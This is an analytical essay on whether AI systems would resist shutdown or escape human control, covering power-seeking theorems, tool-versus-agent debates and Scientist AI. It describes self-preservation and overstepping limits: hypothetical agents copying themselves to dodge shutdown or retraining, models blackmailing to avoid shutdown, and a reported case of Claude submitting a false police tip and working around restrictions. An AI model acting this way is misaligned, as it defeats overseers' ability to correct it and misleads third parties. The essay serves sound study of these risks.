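Nine of the ten things the agent might want most require it to be running, so in those nine cases it does better by staying on. This holds even if the agent does not fear death or value its own existence.

Turner and colleagues reach a more general result by swapping the scores a goal gives to outcomes. If a goal makes shutdown the best outcome, swapping shutdown's score with an alternative's produces a new goal that makes the alternative best. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has at least one partner that favours staying on, and under the right conditions at least half of the ways of rearranging any goal's scores favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure to at least three-quarters for one small example with more alternatives to shutdown. In the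 ten-outcome example, nine swaps are possible, so nine goals favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown.

They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it, they work out how well an agent could do from its present position under each possible goal, and take the average. In symbols, the power of an agent in state s is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

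Here V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onward, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over possible reward functions. γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts compared with the same reward one step earlier, and the fraction in front converts the total into an amount per step.

Suppose each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is off has no choices, so its power is the average of a single random number, 1/2. An agent that can move to any of n outcomes and stay there can pick the best of n random numbers, which on average is n/(n + 1). Its power is therefore 2/3 with two outcomes and 9/10 with nine.

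Turner and colleagues apply their results to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, whereas a player who escapes can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Under most reward functions, it is therefore best to avoid being caught right away, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's real scoring. The researchers conclude that agents which maximise their average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

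### What the arithmetic assumes

Developers do not pick goals at random, and they can reward a system for shutting down when asked. Suppose training makes shutdown 81 times as likely to be the best outcome as any one of the other nine outcomes. The probability that shutdown is best is then 81/(81 + 9) = 9/10, which reverses the original result. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

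The agent in the example also looks ahead. An agent that cared only about the next moment would ignore the nine later outcomes and compare being off only with whatever came immediately after staying on. With random scores, it would prefer each half the time. This supports Fourie's proposal to shorten the period over which a system plans, although this would make the system less useful for long tasks.

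In the example, resisting shutdown has no drawbacks and always succeeds, but real attempts can fail. With random scores between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average and staying on is worth 0.9. If a failed attempt led to an outcome worth 0, an agent facing these average values would gain from resisting only if its chance of success were above 0.5/0.9, or about 56%. Good security can therefore remove the reason to resist without changing the system's goal.

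The theorems also describe optimal policies, which get as much reward as possible, in a world with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal and often see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to extend to such systems but have not proved it.

Goal misgeneralisation is a further difficulty. The theorems show which behaviour would earn the most reward under a given reward function, but a trained network may not be pursuing the reward its developers used. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to go right. Even if nearly every reward function favours staying on, a network trained with one of them may have learned habits that have nothing to do with shutdown. To resist shutdown for the reason given in the earlier example, the network must be able to foresee it, compare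 it with the alternatives and find an action that prevents it.

### More options, survival and power

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests Bostrom's thesis on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. In any single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. This is consistent with the nine-in-ten result, because "staying on" in that example covers nine different plans. Sia has a one-in-two chance of preferring shutdown to any particular one of those plans, but only a one-in-ten chance of preferring it to all nine.

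Gallow does find a bias toward keeping options open. In one example, each day for many days, Sia can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. Sia will very probably wait on the first day, since only one of the many possible plans takes the first prize.

But keeping options open can mean risking survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a Sia with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, even though it would have a 42% chance of dying within three rounds. This is a good objection to reading the theorems as proof of a survival instinct. It is less reassuring about an ordinary shutdown, where staying on leaves more options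 and carries little risk.

Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible likewise has no reason to stop on the way to acquire a data centre. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the related problem that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Buying a lottery ticket raises your chance of being rich, but few people would call it a sensible way to promote that goal.

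Gallow finds keeping one's desires the most plausible of the subgoals on Bostrom's list. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Two of the three possible futures require Sia to keep its desires. If each future is equally likely to be Sia's favorite, it will keep its desires two times out of three. Gallow accepts that Sia may therefore be unlikely to let people shut it down to change its desires.

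*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes even this. It argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. A woman who gives up her goal of running a marathon and stops training is not failing to pursue that goal, because she no longer has it. This seems right about someone who changes her mind, but it is less convincing about the garden robot, which knows on Thursday that its engineers will retrain it on Friday. On Thursday its goal is still wet soil, and leaving the garden would be a means to it.

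Gallow thinks these biases at most weakly support Bostrom's larger conclusion that catastrophe is the default result of creating a superintelligence. A bias can make an act more likely and still leave it unlikely. For example, people asked to choose a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but any particular person is still very unlikely to choose 500 million.

David Thorstad is also sceptical. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the fear of AI disempowering humanity rests on a strong version of instrumental convergence, which none of the leading defences establishes. Avoiding shutdown certainly requires much less than taking power over everyone, since an agent could do it by persuading its operator to wait a few days.

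In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but doubts that it predicts much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often cannot say which of its options gives it more power. For example, a pilot's licence gives more power than a law degree to someone who wants to cross the Arctic, but less to someone who wants to overturn a will. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would be useful for almost any goal. No present chatbot has such a chance. But an operator who wants to correct a system does not need a general way to rank options by power, because being shut down usually leaves the system with fewer options than staying on.

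### A Go program that considers bribery

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the way people combine orthogonality with the fear of superintelligence. In their reconstruction, the argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A system that could escape our control would need general intelligence like ours, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. Orthogonality holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

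Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go program, a greatly improved version of DeepMind's AlphaGo. People who fear superintelligence suppose that this program could realise that it can't win if it is turned off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but they assume it would never conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. If the program can think beyond the game about things like banks, they see no reason why it couldn't also question its goal.

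Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could question its goal but would need some standard for judging the answer. For example, a system whose goal is to make paperclips might consider adopting the goal of protecting ecosystems instead. It would still judge the new goal by how many paperclips would result, so it would usually keep the goal it has. Similarly, a program whose only goal is to win at Go can understand the sentence "killing all humans has negative utility", but if "utility" means games won, it will judge the sentence false where the killing wouldn't affect the number of wins.

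Häggström describes a case in which the paperclip system does change its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip unless it agrees to care about ecosystems instead, and promises a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The system accepts because that will lead to more paperclips, so its reasoning is entirely instrumental even though it gives up the goal that guided it.

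This answers the charge of inconsistency, but only for a system with one settled final goal. Häggström says that if the system abandoned paperclips for something worthier, then making paperclips was never its whole goal. That is true by definition, but it gives no reason to expect a real system to have such a simple goal. People often have several conflicting aims and revise them after reflection. A language model trained on human writing may be more like people than like the paperclip system. Häggström also leaves open whether objective moral truths exist that could change an agent's goals.

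However, a system that can reflect on its goal might still decide to keep it even if its engineers disagree, as people often keep their plans after hearing objections. Müller and Cannon allow that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. A system needs to understand shutdown to resist correction, but it does not need to surpass human beings at everything.

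### Resistance without a desire for power

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI researcher Yann LeCun have argued that a desire to dominate is a product of human evolution and that a machine would have one only if somebody built it in. Turner and colleagues cite both among those who suspect that fears of power-seeking AI come from imagining machines as people. Omohundro's language is open to this suspicion, since he told his audience in 2008 that the chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

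Bostrom answers that an instrumental subgoal need not feel like an urge or resemble one. Most people file their tax returns because not filing would cause trouble that interfered with nearly everything else they want, and nobody supposes that they have a drive to file. Similarly, the agent in the ten-outcome example stays on without any desire for power.

Pinker and LeCun's objection works better against the idea that a machine would want to rule people. Avoiding one shutdown requires far less than a desire to rule, and the tax example shows only that an agent can do something useful without a special desire to do it. The practical disagreement is over whether dangerous tendencies would have to be built in, as Pinker and LeCun think, or whether designers would have to counteract them, as Omohundro thinks. The answer for a particular system depends on its training, which can instil tendencies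 nobody intended. For example, when models used blackmail to avoid a shutdown, Kutasov and colleagues partly blamed science fiction in the training text. A model could learn to resist shutdown from stories about machines that resist, without first working out that staying on would help it achieve anything.

The essay from Responsible Intelligent Systems that criticised Omohundro grants that a program with a wide enough search space would find the tactics he describes. It doubts that a completely general search space could be manageable, because it would have to cover endless concepts, experiences and ways of classifying things. But to resist being shut down, an agent would only need a search space that includes the shutdown and some way of preventing it. Müller and Cannon ask more narrowly how a chess program could ever step outside the board.

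Some programs can choose only from options their designers have listed one by one. Language models do not need such a list, because they have learned from text that describes servers, passwords and people who switch things off. An agent built on one can consider any action it can put into words, although it can carry out only those its tools allow. How well such an agent would plan to resist correction depends on its abilities, which can't be inferred from the range of actions it can consider.

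### Resisting people to serve them

The incoherence argument rests on the assumption that a machine would need purposes of its own to break free of human purposes. Suppose a hospital assigns an agent to keep its wards supplied with saline. When a technician comes to shut the agent down for an upgrade, it predicts that a ward will run out during the shutdown, so it copies itself to another server and keeps placing orders.

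A person chose this agent's final goal, so premise 2 is true of it in the strongest sense. Its subgoal of staying on follows from that goal and what it predicts about the upgrade. The technician cannot shut it down, even though it has not reflected on its ends, endorsed them or acquired an interest in its own survival.

A defender of the argument can say that the agent has not broken free, because it still serves the hospital. That is true if "human purposes" means the goal people gave it. But the hospital also wants to be able to shut the agent down. If human purposes include everything the hospital wants, the agent is working against one of them, even though it has no purpose of its own. Neither description is contradictory.

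The garden robot that avoids Friday's retraining is harder to defend as a faithful servant than the hospital agent, because it is protecting sodden soil that nobody wanted. The hospital technician can at least see what the agent is trying to do, and she may even agree that the ward needs saline, but she still has to find the other server.

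## Whether a capable AI system can remain a tool

The hospital with the saline agent, like most buyers of a tool, wanted both usefulness and control. Wiener argued in his 1960 essay that the two conflict.

### The clever slave

Wiener compared machines with slaves. He thought slavery was self-contradictory as well as cruel, because a master wants a slave to be intelligent enough to help with his tasks but also subservient. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener wrote. He thought a Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes, and he expected the same trouble from machines as they improved.

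According to the incoherence argument, a machine that escapes human purposes is a contradiction, but Wiener sees the contradiction in the perfect tool. If he is right, people who want a machine to be both completely intelligent and completely obedient are asking for something impossible.

The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because the Greek had wishes of his own before he was enslaved and a machine might have none. If Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, an extremely intelligent system could have the single goal of doing what its owner says. But part of Wiener's story holds whatever the slave wants. If the Roman asks which of two farms to buy and can't follow the Greek's reasoning about soil and rents, he will buy whichever one the Greek recommends. Even if the Greek is loyal, the Roman is no longer making the decision, although he is still legally the master.

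"Tool" can describe a thing's relation to its user, who decides what to do with it. Aristotle could call a slave a living tool in this sense, though master and slave were both human beings. The word can also describe how a thing works, for example that it has no aims. A hammer is a tool in both senses, but a capable AI system can be a tool in only one of them. Several proposals try to keep people in charge by building systems that have no aims, or only small ones.

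### Advice without action

One such proposal came from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, for ignoring what he called tool AI. His main example, in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick the driver into taking it.

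In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would do best by some measure, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, whereas the tool shows the user the calculation. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all modern software and leave out the instruction to act. He considered it "a category error" to describe such a program as "wanting" something. He distinguished it from a confined AI with goals of its own, since a tool would have no reason to escape. He thought we should assume by default that AI with general intelligence would work as a tool.

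His examples suggest that whether a program is a tool depends largely on how people set it up. IBM's quiz program Watson could display its best answers with a score for each, or it could speak one of them aloud on the television show *Jeopardy!*. The calculation was the same, but in the first case a person decided what to do with the result. One commenter on the critique pointed out that such a tool would be fairly easy to turn into an agent, and that Karnofsky had said so himself.

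Yudkowsky replied that much of the difficulty lies in showing the calculation to the user, a step that sounds harmless. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, the recommendation rested on a tree of billions of possible sequences of moves. If a program recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, nobody can confirm that the protein will work by reading the sequence. The program therefore has to choose an explanation as well as a plan, and it needs some standard for choosing.

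Suppose a program's answers are judged by whether they leave the user with accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky borrowed an example in which a patient asks such a program, which can affect the world only by displaying text, for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will soon die and that nothing can be done. The patient despairs and dies, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

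This is a strong objection to a tool that chooses its words for their effect on the reader. It is weaker against Google Maps, which displays a route without working out how the driver will feel about it. Karnofsky could insist on simpler tools like this, but their explanations would not help much with a plan as complicated as the cancer cure.

Human approval works best when a plan's faults are obvious. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering proposes either killing everyone or curing all diseases and making everyone young and immortal. Any user would reject the first plan. But a commenter on Karnofsky's critique imagined a program that, when asked for peace on earth, displays "press Enter for achieving peace". The user approves the plan, and two years later nothing is left but sunshine and crickets.

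### The cost of waiting for a person

Yudkowsky also doubted that the natural role of software is to give advice. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture without asking the driver, because the driver's opinion would be slow to get and not very useful. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops this into a general argument that agents will outcompete tools.

The economic part relies on Amdahl's law, which says how much a process gains when only some of it gets faster. If a person's checking takes up a share h of the time, and everything else becomes s times as fast, then

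speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a trader's approval takes up half the time between a price change and a purchase, so h is 0.5. Software ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1.8 times as fast, and even infinitely fast software would at most double its speed, a limit that a rival can avoid by removing the trader.

A person may also stop being useful as a check. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, according to Branwen, players were increasingly winning because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

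Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which examples to study, which experiments to run and how long to think will usually learn more than one that takes whatever data people give it. An agent can also match any tool by not acting. This comparison covers performance but not risk. An agent that can send payments can send them to the wrong person, and its ability to refrain helps only if it refrains at the right times. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but expects the pressure to use agents to continue.

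Branwen's title, "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs", attributes to AIs a want that belongs mostly to people. Branwen says that nobody wants directions for their own sake, because we want to reach our destination without driving. A tool that becomes an agent for this reason hasn't escaped from anyone, since its owners took the person out of the process because she was slow. That fits Samuel's view of machines well, but it also means that a system can leave somebody's moment-to-moment control without any change in its goals.

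Events have favoured Branwen's prediction over Karnofsky's. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible" and that the agentic abilities of AI systems had progressed exponentially. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) recalls an older prediction that society would reject autonomous agents unless somebody found a credible way to make them safe, and observes that this rejection has not happened. By late 2026, agents in companies' internal tests were using live websites without anyone approving each step. People still use AI for advice, but the most capable systems are no longer advisory by default.

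### Services that come to an end

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) accepted that AI would automate nearly everything but denied that this required a single, general agent. He thought of advanced AI as a large collection of services. His main example is a translation system, which takes in a text and returns another, and then the task is over. The system might translate better if it knew a lot about chemistry, history and psychology, but engineers who optimised it for quality and efficiency would push it to spend its computing only on translation.

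Building a better translator could be a service too, with its own beginning and end. Drexler expected that services for developing new services would together provide whatever people might want from a general agent. Some of the new services would be agents built for particular tasks. He argued that a general agent that kept rewriting itself would add risk but little value.

Drexler argues that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis limits his instrumental convergence thesis. The orthogonality thesis implies that even a superintelligent system could have the goal of translating one letter in the next ten seconds. Such a system would gain little from instrumental subgoals like acquiring resources or staying switched on next week. Without the time limit, it could keep checking its work forever, as Bostrom's paperclip agent could.

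Many tasks, unlike translation, require decisions about what to do next. The small publisher with unpaid invoices could buy one service to find them, another to draft reminders and a third to send them. But when a bookshop disputes a bill, somebody has to decide how to respond. If the publisher decides, the work has to wait for her again. If software decides, the services together amount to an agent, even if none of them is one by itself. Drexler warned that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and he wrote that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in systems of services needed further study.

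Training could still give a bounded service a goal that nobody chose. But a translation system that runs for ten seconds has few opportunities to act on such a goal, which is a good reason to prefer bounded services for the tasks they can handle. Drexler presented his model partly as a description of how AI develops and partly as a recommendation. The recommendation still looks sensible, but his claim that people would have little incentive to build general agents looks much weaker than it did in 2019.

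### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Karnofsky's tool and Drexler's services limit what a system does. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose building a system, called Scientist AI, that has no preferences about what happens. They argue that dangerous agency requires three things: intelligence, the means to act, and goal-directedness, or preferring some outcomes to others. Scientist AI is supposed to be highly intelligent but have no goals and very limited means to act. It answers a question by giving the probability that a statement is true.

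An ordinary language model doesn't meet this standard, because it learns from text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training would differ. Engineers would first rewrite the data to separate facts from claims. "Newton has an apple" would become a record that Newton said so in 1666, and the system would have to estimate whether he had one. If somebody flooded the internet with statements that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people making them, but it wouldn't necessarily come to agree.

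The other change is that training would never score a prediction by what happened after the system gave it. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, can reward a model for the effects of its actions. If changing the world never improves the system's score, training gives it no incentive to learn to do so.

The patient's question is a hard case for this plan, because a prediction of death can help to cause the death. Fornasiere and colleagues would instead ask the system how likely the patient would be to die if its answer to the patient were 90%. The question fixes the 90%, so the system is not choosing that number for its effects. They admit that getting accurate estimates for such hypothetical cases is an open problem.

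In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the safety argument takes the form of a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Suppose we group all the predictors that random starting weights could give so that each group has similar scores on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

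Those numbers are invented, and the argument depends on the real ones being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they consider would require either very large errors or many false reassurances that fit together. They expect C to be modest because training doesn't reward consequences. These are reasonable arguments, but the proof assumes the limit on C. It also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor.

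That last exclusion matters most for whether the system stays a tool. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and having other software carry out the answers. A predictor with no preferences can therefore remain a tool while being part of a larger system that is not one, because the larger system steers toward an outcome.

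According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, the biggest practical objection to Bengio's Scientist AI was until recently that people want agents, but Bengio now believes that its predictor can be made into a capable agent without losing the safety guarantees. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a separate program that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor would forecast the likely consequences, and people could have the system block the patch if the estimated risk of harm were too high.

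In such an arrangement, the goal is in code that people can read, which is an important advantage over an agent whose training may have left it with a goal nobody chose. If the publisher's invoice agent worked this way and started sending threats, she could look up exactly what someone had told it to achieve. The main obstacles are practical. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls Scientist AI an architectural bet and says that approaches promising safety by design usually depart from the standard way of training leading models. Wiblin mentions critics who doubt that the method would be so sound in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

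### Electricity and the internet

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as something like a separate species, but they don't propose a new design. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so a normal technology can still transform the world. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future and to prescribe how people should treat it.

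*AI is Not Normal Technology* reads them as saying that AI is merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. It traces their conclusion to the premise that AI's effects arrive gradually, as those of earlier technologies did. It objects that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is more than just another tool.

The objection seems right, because how fast a technology spreads is separate from how any one machine behaves. Cars took decades to become common, but that did not ensure that a particular car's brakes worked. Slow adoption does give people time to find and repair faults while few systems are in use, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence, but it does not help the first firm to install a system that works around its restrictions.

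Narayanan and Kapoor's prescription can be right even if their prediction is wrong, because someone who expects AI systems to become hard to control has even more reason to insist that people stay in charge of them. The critic partly agrees, and thinks the policy conclusions may be correct, though for reasons that have more to do with AI not being a normal technology.

### The Philadelphia tip

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was running in an automated test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly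 selected web pages and perform them.

One of the pages, from a Philadelphia police site, described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending in tips. The model submitted the form, writing that it might have information about the case. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile commentary, adds that the model claimed to remember someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect.

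The police department's system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached the unit that vets tips. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic described the impact of the newly disclosed incidents as minimal, but it turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

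Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic concluded the model was generating example content for its assignment and was not deceiving anyone to achieve a goal. This is plausible, because the model was following instructions to invent tasks and do them. The instructions ruled out logging in, buying things, entering personal data and doing anything destructive, but did not mention submitting forms.

Wiener would have recognised this kind of failure. One of his examples was W. W. Jacobs's story of a monkey's paw that grants wishes. A man wishes for £200 and gets it as a payment from the factory where machinery has just killed his son. In Wiener's telling, the paw has no plan of its own. It grants the man's wish in a way he had not thought to exclude.

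Anthropic calls most of the other cases forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". These cases are better evidence of steering toward an outcome than the false tip is, because Claude got around an obstacle, as the watering robot did when it rolled to the next tap. But somebody had assigned Claude that outcome.

A model could instead have a goal that conflicts with its assignment. In separate research on what it calls agentic misalignment, Anthropic describes models that pursue their "own motivation against a user's instructions", for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. By that standard, the persistence cases look like assigned tasks pursued too far, since people set the goals and the models used means that people had ruled out.

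Saying that the model went too far doesn't fully explain its behaviour. Whoever set the task presumably didn't want it finished no matter what. If a model prefers finishing to stopping across many tasks, that preference isn't part of any single assignment. Training could easily produce it by rewarding completed tasks, just as Goodfire's training rewarded peeking at the answers. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

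A model's preference for finishing tasks may count as an end of its own, depending on how far it would go without anyone's support. A tester could interrupt a task and tell the model that nobody needs the result any more. If the model stops, its goal was to do what the user wanted, though it did so badly. If it carries on and finds ways around attempts to stop it, it now pursues finishing whether or not anyone wants it to, even though the task originally came from a person.

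Either way, the model that sent the tip was not a tool in Karnofsky's sense. It calculated what to write in the form and submitted the text without anyone at Anthropic reading it first. Operational autonomy was enough for it to do this. An employee who had read the text first would almost certainly not have sent it to the police.

### Learning from the ape experiments

The model that gave murder detectives a false tip may not have meant to mislead them. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring intent from such behaviour. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, compare research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its makers don't share, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes human language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on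 anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for. They want research on scheming to avoid the same mistakes.

Anecdotes are especially risky as evidence when people collect them from a huge number of records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search, before the October report, for cases in which a misconfiguration had connected models to the open internet. If an alarming behaviour occurred by accident once in ten million transcripts, a search of 481 million would find about 48 examples, enough to fill a newspaper page even though none involved any aim.

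The warning also applies to reassuring interpretations. Anthropic's conclusion that the model was only producing example content is based on one model's behavior in one test. Anthropic knows its models well, but it has an obvious interest in the milder explanation.

Bengio and colleagues (2026) have a good reply to the sceptics. They grant that intention is hard to establish, but say it can be recognised statistically when a system reliably produces an outcome that behaviour without an aim would almost never reach. Suppose a model would reach an outcome in one trial out of a hundred without aiming at it. The probability that it would reach the outcome by accident in three independent trials out of three is 0.01³, or one in a million. Researchers can apply this test without assuming that the model resembles a human being.

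The test requires repeated trials and a good estimate of how often the outcome would occur by accident. Summerfield and colleagues ask for something similar. Højmark and colleagues came closer to this standard when they compared copies of one model that differed only in what they had learned about the grader.

The Philadelphia tip is a single event, and the model reached the submit button without meeting any obstacle, so the tip gives almost no evidence about whether the model was trying to make the police believe anything. Researchers could learn more from the persistence cases, because they can repeat those tasks, move the restriction and count how often the model stops.

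## The people and institutions around the machine

Nobody at Anthropic read the Philadelphia tip before the model sent it, but people had written the test, connected it to live websites and left it running. Other people had put a tip form on a police website and installed the filter that caught the tip. Some critics think that people are involved in every AI system in this way, and that stories about AI breaking free are frightening mainly because they leave those people out.

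### A stock exchange with nobody left

Johnson and Verdicchio count the people who run a program or robot as part of the AI system, along with the institutions that give its output meaning. For example, a military drone may select its own targets, but people decide when to launch and recall it. Its strike is an act of war only because governments treat it as one. Johnson and Verdicchio call forgetting these people "sociotechnical blindness".

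Johnson and Verdicchio find this blindness in Bostrom, whose scenarios, as they read them, assume that future AI will function without human beings. *AI Anxiety* challenges that assumption by imagining a stock exchange where bots trade with no companies or investors left.

The stock exchange depends on people both to give its trades meaning and to keep it running. A share is a claim on a company, so without companies or owners, a bot that "buys" a share has only changed a number. Somebody also has to supply the electricity and replace broken disks. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that without people there would be no trading, even if the computers kept running.

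However, in their example the people are already gone, and the question is whether the machines could carry on. Most people who worry about losing control of AI are thinking of a time when people are still there. On 1 August 2012 the American firm Knight Capital started using new trading software, which its staff had failed to install on one of the servers. That server sent out a flood of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Trying to fix the problem, the staff removed the new code from the servers where it was working, which made the losses worse. The exchange's companies, investors and technicians were all there that morning, and none of them prevented this. The program had no goal of its own, so the case shows only that being surrounded by people does not keep a machine under control.

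### Who does the upkeep

Milton Mueller, who studies information policy at Georgia Tech, argues in an essay for the Internet Governance Project that a machine could act against its program only if it were alive. It would need physical autonomy, the ability to program itself, a survival instinct and a way to reproduce. He considers physical autonomy the hardest of these, and thinks we are no closer than we were in 1950 to programs that can produce the materials they need. A Georgia Tech press release (2026) on his research adds that a data centre could not maintain itself without human help.

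People can stop a machine that needs them by withdrawing their help, but only if they know they should, agree to do it and can cope with the consequences. The technician who replaces disks in a data centre may have no idea what the customers' programs are doing. The people who refuel a drone may not agree to stop, because they are not the people it threatens. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves point out that switching machines off will have worse consequences the more we depend on them. The hospital could stop its saline agent by cutting the power to every server, but that would also stop everything else the servers do for the wards.

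A data centre would also fail slowly if people neglected it. If 5% of its working servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60% (0.95¹⁰) would still work after ten years. The power would presumably fail long before that, but even if it lasted only a day, that would be much longer than 45 minutes.

Mueller lists viruses among the simple creatures that compete successfully with humans, but a virus depends completely on its host's cells, so his own example counts against him. Dependence does make a machine less likely to wipe out the people it needs. A system that needed people to run its power stations, and could foresee what would happen without them, would have a reason to keep them alive. But dependence gives little protection against lesser harms.

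Automated upkeep would remove even that limit. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who fears that people will automate one industry after another until the industries can sustain an economy without us. Critch sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, which is a personal estimate rather than a calculated one. The paper also cites Scott Alexander's idea that automated companies could form self-sufficient sectors. For example, a mine might sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. Johnson and Verdicchio's exchange would then be trading shares in working companies, but there would still be nobody who wanted the money.

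Mines, power grids and chip factories still employ many people. Johnson and Verdicchio would add that automating them all would take countless human decisions. That is true, but an economy without people could come about without anyone deciding to build it, if each owner decided to automate their own factory.

### Out of control and still answerable

Critics also worry that talk of autonomous machines gives their makers an excuse. Schlienger, who argued that code is human writing, says the supposed autonomy of AI conceals the interests of those behind it, as when a bank blames its computer for refusing a loan.

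In 2004 Andreas Matthias, who described a galloping robot dog running into a child, argued more carefully that sometimes nobody is to blame. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson 2014) quotes him as saying that some machines can change the rules they act on while operating. He thought nobody has enough control over such a machine to take responsibility for what it does, so blaming anyone would be unjust. He called this the responsibility gap. The gap need not serve as an excuse. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, for example, accepted a similar gap for autonomous weapons and concluded that using them is unethical.

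The argument assumes that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control. Several writers Johnson discusses reject this assumption, and the law often doesn't follow it. In the 1860s, a reservoir built for the mill owner John Rylands in Lancashire burst through old shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's mine. Rylands had employed competent contractors and knew nothing about the shafts, but the House of Lords made him pay without requiring proof that he could control the water after it escaped.

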